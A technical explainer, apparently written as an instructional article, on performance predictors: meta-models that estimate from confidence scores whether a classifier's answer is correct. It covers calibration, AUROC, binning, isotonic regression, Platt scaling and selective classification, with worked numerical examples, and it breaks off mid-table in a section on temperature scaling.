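# Predicting whether a classifier's answer is correct from its confidence scores

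## What a performance predictor is

A performance predictor is a model that estimates how likely another model is to be right. Suppose an image classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes labels one photograph "deer" with a confidence of 0.8. The 0.8 comes from the softmax, a formula that turns the network's ten raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and it need not match how often the classifier is right at that confidence. To measure how often it is right, a user has to gather labelled photographs on which the classifier gave a confidence of about 0.8 and count the correct answers. A performance predictor does this over the whole range of confidence, and many predictors use more than the top class's confidence.

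Papers on the subject use several names for the same parts, so it helps to fix them. The *base model* is the classifier, or language model, whose success someone wants to predict. The *outcome* of an answer is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not. A *confidence score* is a number the base model gives for its answer, usually the probability of its top class. The *meta-model* is a second model that learns from past outcomes, and "performance predictor" is another name for it. Its inputs are *meta-features*: the top-class confidence, the gap between the first and second class, the entropy of the class probabilities (how evenly they spread over the classes), or an activation from inside the network. The meta-model estimates

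P(outcome = 1 | meta-features),

which is the share of correct answers among all instances with the same meta-features. The condition matters. Suppose 80% of all answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right, but only 70% of those where a single rival class took nearly all of the remaining 0.2. For such a photograph, a predictor that reads only the top confidence should return 0.8 and one that also reads the runner-up should return 0.7. Neither is mistaken.

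The basic method, used in *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026), is to run the base model on labelled images that were not in its training data, mark each answer 1 or 0 according to whether it is correct, and train an ordinary two-class classifier, the meta-model, to predict the marks. The images have to be held out because a network is often nearly perfect on its own training data, which would leave the meta-model very few errors to learn from.

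### What the meta-model may read

The usual vocabulary for access comes from Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*. They write the base model as ŷ = F(x), where x is the input and ŷ the vector of class probabilities. A *blackbox* meta-model G gets that vector and nothing else:

z = G(ŷ).

Here z is the predictor's own score. The simplest case needs no training at all: z is the largest entry of ŷ, the *softmax response*, which other papers call maximum softmax probability. For the *whitebox* case, Chen and colleagues treat the network as a chain of layers. The first layer turns x into x₁, the second turns x₁ into x₂, and so on until the last one produces xₙ = ŷ. The meta-model may use all of these:

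z = G(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

Since xₙ is the output itself, a whitebox meta-model has everything a blackbox one has, and with unlimited data it could never do worse. With only a few thousand labelled examples, it can do worse because it has far more inputs to fit. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of inputs with *probes*, which are small linear classifiers that each predict the image's class from one layer's activations alone, while the base model stays frozen. The meta-model then takes the probes' outputs as input instead of the raw activations.

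Much work falls between these two definitions. *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* (Elder, Arnold et al., 2020) describes the base model as a black box that gives only class probabilities. But its meta-model also uses the confidences of three "proxy" models, trained on the same task as the base model, and two measures of how far an instance lies from typical training data. All of these need the raw input. So when such a predictor beats a simple table of confidences, the gain may come entirely from the input rather than from better use of the base model's outputs.

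At prediction time, Totakura and Chakraborty's meta-model, an image network, takes only the photograph as input. They call this a complete blackbox setup, and it can predict whether the base model would fail without running it. A variant also uses the base model's softmax response. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes a similar predictor, called an *assessor*. It predicts a system's score from the input and a description of the system, and it can learn from the test results of many systems at once.

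| Setting | Base model's outputs | Raw input | Base model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbox, as Chen and colleagues define it | yes | no | no |
| Meta-model of Elder and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Basic meta-model of Totakura and Chakraborty | no | yes | no |
| Assessor of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues | no | yes, with a description of the system | no |
| Whitebox, as Chen and colleagues define it | yes | no | yes |

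"White-box" and "black-box" have different meanings in work on language models, which write text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign each a probability. The Python package *UQLM* (2025) and *DECK* (2026), a study of false statements by language models, both classify methods that use these probabilities as white-box. In *DECK*, "black-box" means that only sampled text is available. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) has three categories: white-box methods use hidden activations, grey-box methods use probabilities and entropy, and black-box methods are for a closed model, where a second, open model processes its text to supply the features. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, token probabilities are output, so a meta-model that uses only those is blackbox, even though *UQLM* would classify it as white-box.

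### Three uses for the same number

The first use of a performance predictor is to estimate the probability that the classifier is correct on a single instance. If missing an error is ten times as bad as doing a human check, the check is worthwhile whenever this probability is below 0.9. That rule only works if the classifier is correct on 90% of the instances to which the predictor assigns 0.9.

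In *selective classification*, a system accepts the answers that score above some threshold and withholds the rest, perhaps passing them to a person or a slower model. Only the order of the scores matters for this, and Chen and colleagues say their score need not be a probability. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) calls the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones *failure prediction*.

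The third use is to estimate accuracy on a batch of data without labels. *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set* (Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues, 2020) averages the predicted probabilities over the batch, so if half the instances get 0.9 and half get 0.7, the estimate is 80%. Elder and colleagues found that averaging gave better estimates than turning each prediction into a yes or no and counting the yeses. For example, if every instance has a 0.7 chance of success, counting yeses gives an estimate of 100%, while averaging correctly gives 70%.

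A predictor can work well for one of these uses and fail at another. For example, if the base model is right 93% of the time, a predictor could return 0.93 for every photograph. It would estimate batch accuracy very well as long as the mix of photographs stayed the same, but it would be useless for deciding which answers to reject because it gives them all the same score.

### How to measure a predictor

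*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed success rates. If a classifier gives 200 answers a confidence of 0.8 and 160 are right, that confidence is calibrated; if only 140 are right, it is ten percentage points too high. The *expected calibration error*, a common summary, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. If half the answers are ten points too confident and the other half are calibrated, the error is 0.05.

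*Ranking* is how well the scores place correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.3, three of the four pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

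Halving all four scores keeps their order, so the AUROC is still 0.75, but it changes them a lot as probabilities. The *Brier score* reflects this change because it is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. A prediction of 0.8 has a squared difference of 0.04 if the answer was right and 0.64 if it was wrong, so lower is better. The Brier score is about 0.19 for the original four scores and about 0.23 for the halved ones. Because it depends on both calibration and ranking, a better Brier score alone does not show which of the two improved.

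When a system can reject instances, two further quantities apply. *Coverage* is the share of instances it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Gogulapati (2026) reports an example in *ShiftGuard*. With no rejection, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, was wrong on 708 of 10,000 test images (7.08%). With a threshold on the entropy of its outputs, its coverage was 84.82% and its selective risk was 2.05%.

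Moving the threshold trades selective risk against coverage and traces what *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) and other papers call the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve, *AURC*, is the average selective risk as the system accepts one more answer at a time, starting with the most confident. If the answers in that order are right, right, wrong, right, the error rates after each answer are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and their average, the AURC, is about 0.15.

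*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that a better AUROC does not always mean better accuracy on the accepted answers. AUROC gives no extra weight to confident mistakes, which are the ones a system is most likely to accept. For example, two predictors might rank the same ten answers, two of which are wrong. The first predictor ranks one wrong answer first and the other last, while the second ranks them fifth and sixth. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, but if the system accepts only the top four answers, selective risk is 25% with the first predictor and zero with the second.

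### Where the idea came from

Speech recognition researchers began predicting correctness early because recognisers made so many mistakes. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation* (1997), Gillick, Ito and Young built on several earlier studies and defined confidence as the probability that a recognised word is correct. They estimated it from five meta-features, mostly by logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. One feature was the share of the recogniser's hundred best transcriptions that had the word in the same place. Another was the number of states active in the recogniser's search, which would now be called a whitebox feature. They fitted the confidence model on speech kept separate from both the recogniser's training data and the final test data.

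That paper already contains much of the modern programme. On test data from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, the model gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of 0.585, against 0.526 for a baseline that gave every word the same chance of being right. The gain was real but not large. Confidence was more informative when averaged over each speaker's words. In each of the four collections, a speaker's mean confidence had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.89 with the share of that speaker's words the recogniser got right. Later work at Microsoft, *Calibration of Confidence Measures In Speech Recognition*, covered the blackbox version of the problem, which is to improve confidence scores without access to the recogniser's internals.

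Machine learning researchers developed performance predictors for a different purpose, which was to combine classifiers. Ortega, Koppel and Argamon (2001), in *Arbitrating among competing classifiers using learned referees*, trained a "referee" for each classifier to describe where it was reliable, then used the most reliable classifier for each example. Accuracy rose greatly when the referees could also use intermediate concepts from inside the classifiers. *Grading*, a method from the same year, also trained one meta-classifier per base classifier, using the original input as features and whether the base classifier's prediction was correct as the label.

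In *Predicting Classification Decisions with Data Point Based Meta-learning* (2007), Cramer, Rauch and colleagues trained a meta-classifier on some data sets to predict whether a base classifier would be correct on individual data points in others. Across 25 pairings of meta- and base classifier, its predictions were right 72% of the time on average, compared with 65% for always guessing that the base classifier would be correct. They also noted that averaging the individual predictions gives an estimate of accuracy on a whole data set.

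The terms base model, meta-model and performance predictor come mostly from a group at IBM, whose papers from 2018 to 2020 all include Jiří Navrátil as an author. Chen and colleagues wrote about meta-models and confidence scoring. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (Arnold, Boston and colleagues, 2020) used "performance prediction" for estimating accuracy on unlabelled data from a deployed system. Taskazan and colleagues then described the performance predictor as a meta-model that uses a base model's confidences and outcomes.

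### Two open questions

The IBM papers also raise the two questions that matter most in building such a predictor. One is whether a more complex predictor works better. A *one-score predictor* maps a single confidence score to a probability, using a table of bins, a rising step function (isotonic regression) or a logistic curve. A *multi-feature predictor* combines several meta-features, using logistic regression, boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) or a neural network. Some papers loosely call multi-feature predictors "parametric". Taskazan and colleagues chose bins after more complex meta-models did no better in early experiments.

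The other question is whether the base model's internals improve a predictor that already has the outputs. Chen and colleagues found a clear gain when many training labels were wrong and almost none when the labels were clean, so the answer may depend on the conditions. This matters in practice because reading a network's layers requires access to the network, and a customer using a commercial model over the internet usually gets only its answers and, with some providers, its token probabilities.

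## How a predictor is built, from bins to boosted trees

Taskazan and colleagues settled on a lookup table as their predictor. To build one, a developer runs the base model on labelled instances and records a confidence score and an outcome for each, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width and puts each outcome into the bin that contains its confidence score. For every bin, it stores the lower and upper bounds, the mean of the outcomes (the share of correct answers) and their standard deviation.

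To predict, the algorithm finds the bin for a new score and returns the stored mean and standard deviation. For a batch, it does this for every instance and averages the means.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled instances, uses five bins, and then receives a new batch of 200 instances without labels.

| Confidence | Labelled instances | Correct | Success rate | Spread of outcomes | Standard error | New batch | Expected correct |
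|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.097 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 80 | 32 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.055 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.040 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 250 | 185 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.028 | 50 | 37 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.013 | 50 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 762 | 0.762 | | | 200 | 132.5 |

The base model is right on 762 of the 1,000 labelled instances, so its test accuracy is 76.2%. But half of the labelled instances have a confidence above 0.8, compared with only a quarter of the 200 new ones. For the new instances, the table predicts 132.5 correct answers, an accuracy of 66.25%. A developer who used the test accuracy instead would give an estimate about ten points higher.

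This works only if the success rate within each bin is the same in the new batch as in the labelled data. If answers with a confidence above 0.8 are now right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the expected accuracy is 63.75%. The predictor would still return 66.25%, because it has no labels from the new batch.

The published algorithm also has no rule for a new score that lands in an empty bin, so an implementation has to add one, such as using the nearest bin with data. A base model with two classes never has a top confidence below 0.5, so the two lowest bins in this table would be empty. With more bins, some could be empty for any base model.

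### Spread and standard error

The standard deviation in each bin is easy to misread as the error of the predictor. For outcomes of 0 and 1 with a success rate of a, it equals

√(a(1 − a)).

In the lowest bin, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. If the developer labelled 2,000 instances in that bin and a quarter were still correct, it would still be 0.43, because it measures how much single outcomes vary, and labelling more instances doesn't change that.

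The standard error measures how far the stored success rate is likely to be from the true one:

√(a(1 − a)/n),

where n is the number of labelled instances in the bin. This does shrink with more labels. It is 0.097 in the lowest bin, which has only 20 instances, and 0.013 in the highest, which has 500. With 2,000 instances in the lowest bin it would be just under 0.01. Elder and colleagues use the standard error as the uncertainty score for their own binning predictor.

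Taskazan and colleagues instead use the standard deviation as a stand-in for the predictor's uncertainty, and label the instances with the largest values first. Since √(a(1 − a)) is largest when a is 0.5, this favours bins where the base model is right about half the time, however many labels those bins already have. In the example, new labels would go to the 0.6 to 0.8 bin (0.439, with 250 labels) before the lowest bin (0.433, with 20 labels). Ranking by standard error would put the lowest bin first, which is also where an extra label would most reduce the error of the batch estimate in this example.

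The standard errors also show roughly how far to trust the 66.25%. If the errors in the five bins are independent, the uncertainty in the stored rates gives the estimate a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Even if the developer knew every rate exactly, accuracy on a batch of 200 instances would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. Together, these two sources of error come to about 3.5 points, again assuming that the rates have not changed.

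### How wide to make the bins

The table returns the same number for every score in a bin. Suppose the base model is right 84% of the time when its confidence is 0.82 and 96% of the time when it is 0.98. The top bin returns 0.90 for both, which is too high for the first score and too low for the second. This bias remains however many labels are collected. Narrower bins reduce it, but each holds fewer instances, so its measured success rate is noisier. Splitting the lowest bin into two bins of ten instances would raise the standard error from 0.097 to about 0.14 in each.

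Over a batch, the bias can cancel out. If the new scores are spread within each bin as the labelled ones were, the estimates that are too high balance those that are too low. But if the new scores cluster near the bottom of the top bin, the batch estimate is too high, even though the table has the right average for that bin.

Testing whether a model is calibrated involves the same trade-off. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that binning can only reduce the apparent calibration error, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. But with too many bins, each has too few instances to distinguish miscalibration from chance.

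In the extreme case of one bin per labelled instance, the table returns 1 or 0 for each instance and matches its own data perfectly, but it predicts badly on new instances. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) recommends choosing the number of bins by cross-validation or a similar method, which means building tables with different numbers of bins on part of the data and keeping the one that best predicts the rest. A rule of thumb in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) is to set the number of bins to about the cube root of the number of labelled instances, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 instances and 100 for a million. Elder and colleagues use ten bins, each 0.1 wide.

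Equal-width bins also fill unevenly, because neural networks tend to be very confident. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that people usually use 10 to 20 bins, and that typically one or two of them contribute most of the measured calibration error. One alternative is to give every bin the same number of instances, which makes the bins narrower where there is more data. In the example, five bins would have 200 instances each. The 500 instances above 0.8 would fill two and a half bins, while everything below 0.4 would share a single bin with 100 instances from the 0.4 to 0.6 range.

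### Isotonic regression and the Platt curve

*Isotonic regression* chooses the bins from the data. It assumes only that a higher confidence never means a lower chance of being right. If sᵢ is the confidence score of labelled instance i, oᵢ its outcome and mᵢ the probability to be fitted, isotonic regression

minimises Σ (oᵢ − mᵢ)², subject to mᵢ ≤ mⱼ whenever sᵢ ≤ sⱼ.

*Calibrating Multi-Class Models* (Johansson, Löfström and Boström, 2021) describes the usual way to solve this. Each instance starts as its own interval. If an interval's success rate is at least as high as that of the next interval up, the algorithm merges the two. It repeats this until the success rate rises from each interval to the next.

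For example, take six instances with confidences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The correct answer at 0.5 comes just before an incorrect one at 0.6, so those two merge, with a success rate of 1/2. That is still higher than the 0 at 0.7, so that instance joins them and the rate drops to 1/3. The last two instances also merge, since both are correct. The fitted function is 0 at 0.3, 1/3 from 0.5 to 0.7, and 1 from 0.8 to 0.9.

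That example also shows the method's main weakness, because the predictor returns a probability of 1 based on only two instances. According to *Probability calibration*, in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, isotonic regression does as well as or better than a logistic curve with more than about 1,000 samples, but it overfits more easily on small data sets.

The logistic curve is known as *Platt scaling*, after John Platt, who proposed it in 1999. It has only two numbers to fit:

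p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·s + B)).

The fitting procedure picks the A and B that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A is negative if answers with higher confidence are right more often. The curve works with little data because all the labels go into estimating two numbers. However, it is always S-shaped, so if the true relation between confidence and success has some other shape, more labels will not fix the mismatch.

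One odd consequence is that this formula can't return its own input. If the confidence scores are already perfectly calibrated, the ideal function is p(s) = s, and no choice of A and B produces it. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, avoid this by first converting the score to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)):

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·ln(s/(1 − s)) + b))).

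With a = 1 and b = 0, every score stays the same. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the formula takes the square root of the odds, which corrects for overconfidence. For example, a confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

Platt also suggested fitting the curve to slightly softened outcomes so that it never has to reach exactly 0 or 1. If the calibration data contain k₊ correct and k₋ incorrect answers, the targets are

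(k₊ + 1)/(k₊ + 2) for a correct answer and 1/(k₋ + 2) for an incorrect one.

With 90 correct and 10 incorrect answers, the targets are 0.989 for correct answers and 0.083 for incorrect ones. The softening is greater for the incorrect answers because there are fewer of them, and it shrinks as the data grow.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression are designed for two classes. With more classes, the usual solution is to calibrate each class against all the others, but this can change the predicted class. Johansson and colleagues instead keep the base model's label and estimate only the probability that it is right. They treat the predicted label as the positive class and everything else as negative, and for Platt scaling they fit one curve for each label. A performance predictor often simplifies this further by using a single curve for all labels, which maps top-class confidence to the probability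 that the answer is correct.

These one-score predictors barely change the ranking, because a rising curve keeps the scores in order and isotonic regression only adds ties.

### Predictors with several meta-features

The most common additions to the top confidence come from the same list of class probabilities. If p₁ is the largest probability and p₂ the next largest, the usual three meta-features are:

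- top confidence: p₁
- top-two gap: p₁ − p₂
- entropy: −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, summed over all classes.

Each can also serve as a confidence score without training. *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026), a study of music classifiers, uses the gap directly and negates the entropy, since low entropy means high confidence.

The gap and the entropy can rank the same answers differently. Suppose an image classifier with ten classes gives two photographs a top confidence of 0.8 each. For the first, one other class gets the remaining 0.2. For the second, the other nine classes share it equally. The first photograph has a smaller gap (0.60 against 0.78), which makes it look riskier, but it also has lower entropy (0.50 against 0.94), which makes it look safer. The meta-model has to learn from outcomes which measure is the better guide for this base model.

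With only two classes, neither the gap nor the entropy adds any information to p₁, because the gap is 2p₁ − 1 and p₁ also determines the entropy. At most, they let a simple model fit a differently shaped curve. This matters for interpreting the experiments, since nine of the fifteen data sets that Elder and colleagues use have two classes.

Logistic regression is the simplest way to combine the three:

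P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁·confidence + w₂·gap + w₃·entropy))).

It fits four numbers. Each meta-feature has the same weight for every prediction, so a small gap lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount whether the top confidence is 0.4 or 0.8.

*Boosted trees* don't have that restriction. Each tree corrects some of the error left by the trees before it, and a logistic function turns their sum into a probability. One tree might check whether the top confidence is above 0.75 and, if so, whether the gap is below 0.65. The gap can then affect the prediction only for confident answers. This flexibility requires many more fitted numbers, because every leaf has its own value. Elder and colleagues search over settings from 100 to 400 trees, with the maximum number of leaves per tree ranging from 3 to 11.

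A small neural network can also fit such interactions, but with smooth curves instead of steps. The learned predictors in *$TCP_\alpha$* are two-layer networks with a logistic output. Chen and colleagues also tried two-layer networks as meta-models, but left them out of their paper because they performed essentially the same as boosted trees.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, use a still simpler model, ridge regression, for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a text or video breaks a rule. The inputs include the top probability, the top-two gap, the entropy of the five most likely tokens, the language model's stated confidence, and flags for answers such as "inconclusive evidence". Ridge regression is a linear model with a penalty on large weights. They chose it partly because the entropy and the top probability carry much of the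 same information, which can make their weights large and unstable without the penalty.

The word "parametric" is a poor guide to how complex a predictor is. Taskazan and colleagues call their table of bins non-parametric and contrast it with more complex "parametric" meta-models. In statistics, a parametric model has a fixed number of coefficients, chosen before anyone sees the data. The Platt curve and logistic regression are parametric in this sense. Boosted trees are not, because the data determine where the trees split and a larger data set can support more of them. A table with exactly five bins is parametric because it has only five rates to fit, but a table whose number of bins grows with the data is non-parametric.

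### The meta-model of Elder and colleagues

Elder and colleagues compare a table of bins with a much larger predictor. Their meta-model combines boosted trees with a logistic regression, and both use the same twelve meta-features.

Four of these depend on the base model's output: the top confidence, the top-two gap, the entropy, and the share of test instances that belong to the class the base model predicted. The last one is there because a base model is more likely to make mistakes on a class that was rare in its training data.

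Six more come from the proxy models, which are a logistic regression, a random forest (the average of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data) and a set of boosted trees. Elder and colleagues train all three on the base model's raw training inputs and labels, so the proxies learn the original task and get no information about the base model's mistakes. Each proxy contributes its top confidence and its top-two gap on the new instance. If all three have low confidence, the instance is probably hard, even when the base model's confidence is high.

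The meta-features indicate how difficult an instance is for other models, but they do not include which class each proxy chose. The meta-model therefore has no direct information about whether the proxies agree with the base model. These features can't show when two models confidently choose different classes, which would be strong evidence that something is wrong.

The last two meta-features measure distance from the training data. One is the score of a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training instances and tests whether a new instance lies inside it. To compute the other, Elder and colleagues compress the training inputs to six dimensions, estimate how densely each class's instances fill the space around the new one, and keep the highest of these densities. A low value means the new instance does not resemble typical members of any class. In all, eight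 of the twelve meta-features require the raw input.

Elder and colleagues also built two variants with the same meta-features. One averages ten random forests trained on different parts of the data. The other uses boosted trees and makes ten predictions for each instance, leaving out some trees at random each time. In both, disagreement among the ten predictions gives a measure of uncertainty, which the main version lacks.

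### Probes on every layer

Chen and colleagues take their extra information from inside the base model, a network of the residual type that is common in image classification. They attach a linear probe to each of its layers. If xᵢ is the output of layer i, the probe calculates

ŷᵢ = softmax(Wᵢxᵢ + bᵢ),

where Wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights that the probe learns. Early layers tend to represent simple patterns and later ones more abstract content, so the probes near the output are generally more accurate.

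The meta-model takes 170 inputs, ten class probabilities from each of 17 probes. Chen and colleagues order the classes by the base model's final probabilities, so the first number from every probe is its probability for the class the base model chose, the second is its probability for the runner-up, and so on. This lets the meta-model learn a pattern, such as earlier layers also giving the chosen class a high probability, without learning it separately for cats and for ships.

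The meta-model is either a logistic regression on all 170 numbers, with a penalty on large weights, or a set of boosted trees. For comparison, Chen and colleagues train the same two kinds of model on only the ten final probabilities. This is a cleaner test of whitebox access than a comparison with a table of bins, because only the inputs change.

### Which data each part may use

A meta-model needs answers from data that the base model did not train on. The base model makes few errors on its training data, and its accuracy at a given confidence can also be higher there than on new data. Suppose a network is right on 99% of its training images when its confidence is above 0.8, but on only 90% of new images in the same confidence range. A table built from the training images would return 0.99 for answers that are right 90% of the time. According to scikit-learn's documentation, calibration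 in general has the same problem, and a calibrator fitted to a classifier's training outputs produces probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

Chen and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into 30,000 for the base model, 10,000 for the meta-model and 10,000 for tuning, and kept the 10,000 test images for the final results. Training on fewer images lowered the base model's accuracy to 90.4%, compared with a reported 92.5% for the same network in the standard setup with all 50,000.

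However, the probes and the meta-model shared the same 10,000 training images. A probe can fit its training images too closely, so its outputs on those images may look more reliable than they will on new ones. A stricter design would train the probes on one part of the data and the meta-model on another.

Elder and colleagues train the meta-model on the base model's test set. This leaves all the training data for the base model, and it suits a developer who already has a finished classifier and a labelled test set. But a fair evaluation of the predictor then needs another labelled set.

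Cross-validation avoids setting data aside. The developer splits the training data into, say, five parts and trains five copies of the base model, each on a different four of the parts. Each copy then classifies the part it was not trained on, so every instance has an outcome from a model that was not trained on it. The developer can fit the meta-model to these outcomes and train a final base model on all the data. But the outcomes come from the five copies, which were each trained on less data than the final model and may make different mistakes. Training five copies is also impractical for a large network.

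Errors are scarce no matter how the developer splits the data. In the worked example, 1,000 labels contain 238 errors. If the base model were 99% accurate, they would contain about ten, and a developer who wanted 500 errors would have to label 50,000 answers. Ten errors are enough to estimate the overall success rate quite closely, but not to learn how twelve meta-features combine. A better base model therefore makes the meta-model harder to train, which Alves and Vermeersch list among the limits of their study.

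One common way to reduce the imbalance between correct and incorrect answers is to discard some of the correct ones. Bachar and colleagues used a set of 1,500 videos, on which the language models were right about 80 to 90% of the time. They dropped correct answers whose meta-features were very close to those of an error, then removed others at random, which typically left about 800 training examples. The alternative is to keep every answer but give the correct ones less weight. Alves and Vermeersch did this for a language model that answered 75% of the training questions correctly, counting each correct answer about a third as much as an incorrect one.

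### When the meta-model needs calibrating

Both fixes distort the probabilities. Suppose the base model gives 900 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and the developer keeps only 100 of the correct ones. Half the answers in the new training set are then correct, so a meta-model with no useful inputs would return 0.5 when the true figure is 0.9. Keeping one ninth of the correct answers divides the odds of success by nine, so an answer with a true probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, would get odds of 11 to 1, a probability of about 0.92.

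This does not affect the ranking, because dividing all the odds by the same number keeps them in order. Multiplying the odds by nine reverses the division exactly. On the log-odds scale, that is a Platt curve with a = 1 and b = ln 9. For Alves and Vermeersch, a fitted Platt curve reduced one predictor's expected calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 and left its AUROC unchanged.

Besides class weights, a difference in grading contributed to that error. Each training question had one reference answer, while validation questions had 1.7 on average, so the same response was more likely to count as correct in validation. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the validation answers against a single reference, the predictor's squared calibration error fell by about half. The answers used to train a meta-model have to be graded by the same rules as the answers whose correctness it will predict.

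Even without reweighting, some meta-models need calibration because of how they work. Random forests rarely return a probability near 0 or 1, because that would require almost all of their trees to agree. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that boosted trees also distort probabilities, in an S-shaped pattern that a Platt curve can correct. Ridge regression fits a straight line to outcomes of 0 and 1, so it can return values below 0 or above 1. Bachar and colleagues convert its scores with either a Platt curve or isotonic regression. Logistic regression is more likely to be calibrated from the start if its formula suits the data and the penalty on its weights is not too strong. A table of bins is calibrated by design because it stores observed success rates.

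The meta-model has to be calibrated on data it wasn't trained on, just as it had to be trained on data the base model hadn't seen. Elder and colleagues hold out 20% of the meta-model's training data and fit an isotonic regression to it, using the softened targets from Platt scaling. With 1,000 labelled instances, this would leave 800 for training the meta-model and 200 for calibration, far below the 1,000 or so that scikit-learn suggests for isotonic regression, so a Platt curve would be safer. A developer who only needs to rank answers, as in selective classification, can skip calibration and train the meta-model on all 1,000 instances.

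## Theory: what a confidence score can and cannot reveal

Bins, isotonic regression and the Platt curve all estimate the same thing: the success rate at each confidence score. Write s for the score, o for the outcome (1 or 0), and

c(s) = E[o | s]

for the expected outcome among all instances with score s, which is their true success rate. Suppose a predictor returns p for all of these instances. Its squared error is (1 − p)² with probability c and p² with probability 1 − c, so the average is

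c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c).

The term c(1 − c) does not depend on p, and (p − c)² is zero only when p = c, so no function of s has a lower expected Brier score than c(s). *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) states the same result for every *proper loss*, which is any error measure whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is the true probability.

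A table of bins estimates the average of c(s) over each bin. A smooth curve or a neural network fitted to the same score may estimate c(s) more accurately, but it has no more information about the instance, and its possible gain is limited. By a bound in *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022), grouping calibrated scores into M bins of equal width adds at most 1/(4M²) to the expected Brier score. For ten bins the limit is 0.0025, and the actual increase is a third of that if the scores are spread evenly over each bin. The limit is four times as high if the success rate changes twice as fast as the score.

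Noise in a table's stored rates also increases its error. With N labels, each bin adds roughly c(1 − c)/N to the expected Brier score, so the whole table adds at most about M/(4N). For ten bins and 1,000 labels, this adds up to another 0.0025. The sum of the two limits is lowest when M is the cube root of 2N, which is close to the cube-root rule of thumb and gives about 13 bins for 1,000 labels. So with calibrated scores and 1,000 labels, a perfect curve's expected Brier score could be lower than a ten-bin table's by at most about 0.005.

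### Recalibration and ranking

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing map, such as a Platt curve with a negative A, leaves it unchanged. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also cover maps that never decrease but may have flat stretches. A threshold on the old score can select any set of answers that a threshold on the new score can select. The reverse is not true, because a flat stretch turns different scores into ties.

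AUROC counts a tied pair as half right, so merging scores into ties can raise or lower it. In the earlier example with six instances, the raw scores put seven of the nine pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.78. Isotonic regression merged the scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which turned the two wrongly ordered pairs into ties and raised AUROC to 0.89. Isotonic regression cannot lower AUROC on the data it was fitted to, because it merges scores only where answers with higher scores were correct no more often. On new data, AUROC may fall because the scores it merged may have tended to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

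Ties cause more trouble in selective classification. Suppose a five-bin table puts 50% of instances in its top bin and 25%, 15%, 8% and 2% in the others. A system that uses the table's output as its score can then have a coverage of 50%, 75%, 90%, 98% or 100%, and nothing in between. Breaking ties by the raw confidence solves this.

A table can also reverse the order of whole bins. If by chance the measured success rate is 0.91 for confidences between 0.7 and 0.8 but 0.89 for those between 0.8 and 0.9, every answer in the lower bin now ranks above every answer in the higher one. Isotonic regression prevents this. Fitting a separate curve for each predicted label, as Johansson and colleagues do for Platt scaling, can change the order too, because the prediction then depends on the label as well as the score. For example, a "cat" at 0.7 may end up above a "dog" at 0.8.

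*Temperature scaling* is a popular method that looks like a one-score predictor but isn't. It divides the network's raw class scores, or *logits*, by a single fitted number T before the softmax. If z₁ is the largest logit, the top-class probability becomes

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z₁ − zₖ)/T)), summed over the other classes k.

Take photograph A with logits (1, 0, −10, −10) and photograph B with logits (2, 0, 0, 0).

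| Temperature | Top-class probability, A | Top-class probability, B |
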